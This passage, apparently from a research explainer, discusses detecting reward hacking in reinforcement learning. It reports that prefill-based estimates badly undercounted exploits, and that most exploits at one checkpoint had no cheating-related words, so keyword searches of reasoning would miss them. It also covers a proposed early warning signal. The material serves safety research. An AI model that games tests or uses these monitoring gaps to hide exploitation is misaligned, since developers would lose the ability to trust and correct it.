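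More targeted searches don't yet solve the problem. EleutherAI tried to estimate very low exploit rates by starting the model's answers with reasoning that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. At early checkpoints, the estimates were about 350 to 100,000 times too low. Most of the exploits the model produced on its own at that stage came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits contained none of the words the researchers associated with cheating, so a search for suspicious reasoning would have missed them.

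A clean audit therefore applies only to the checkpoint that the developer sampled. Auditing the base model isn't enough if fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, as the contaminated solutions in the arithmetic experiment showed. During training, the run supplies fresh samples, about 100,000 every 100 steps in the example, so the developer needs only a better check of some of the high-scoring ones. Beigi and colleagues suggest a possible earlier signal. At successive checkpoints, they asked their model whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. How well the model explained differences between correctness and test acceptance predicted later exploitation, even while the visible exploit rate was still low.
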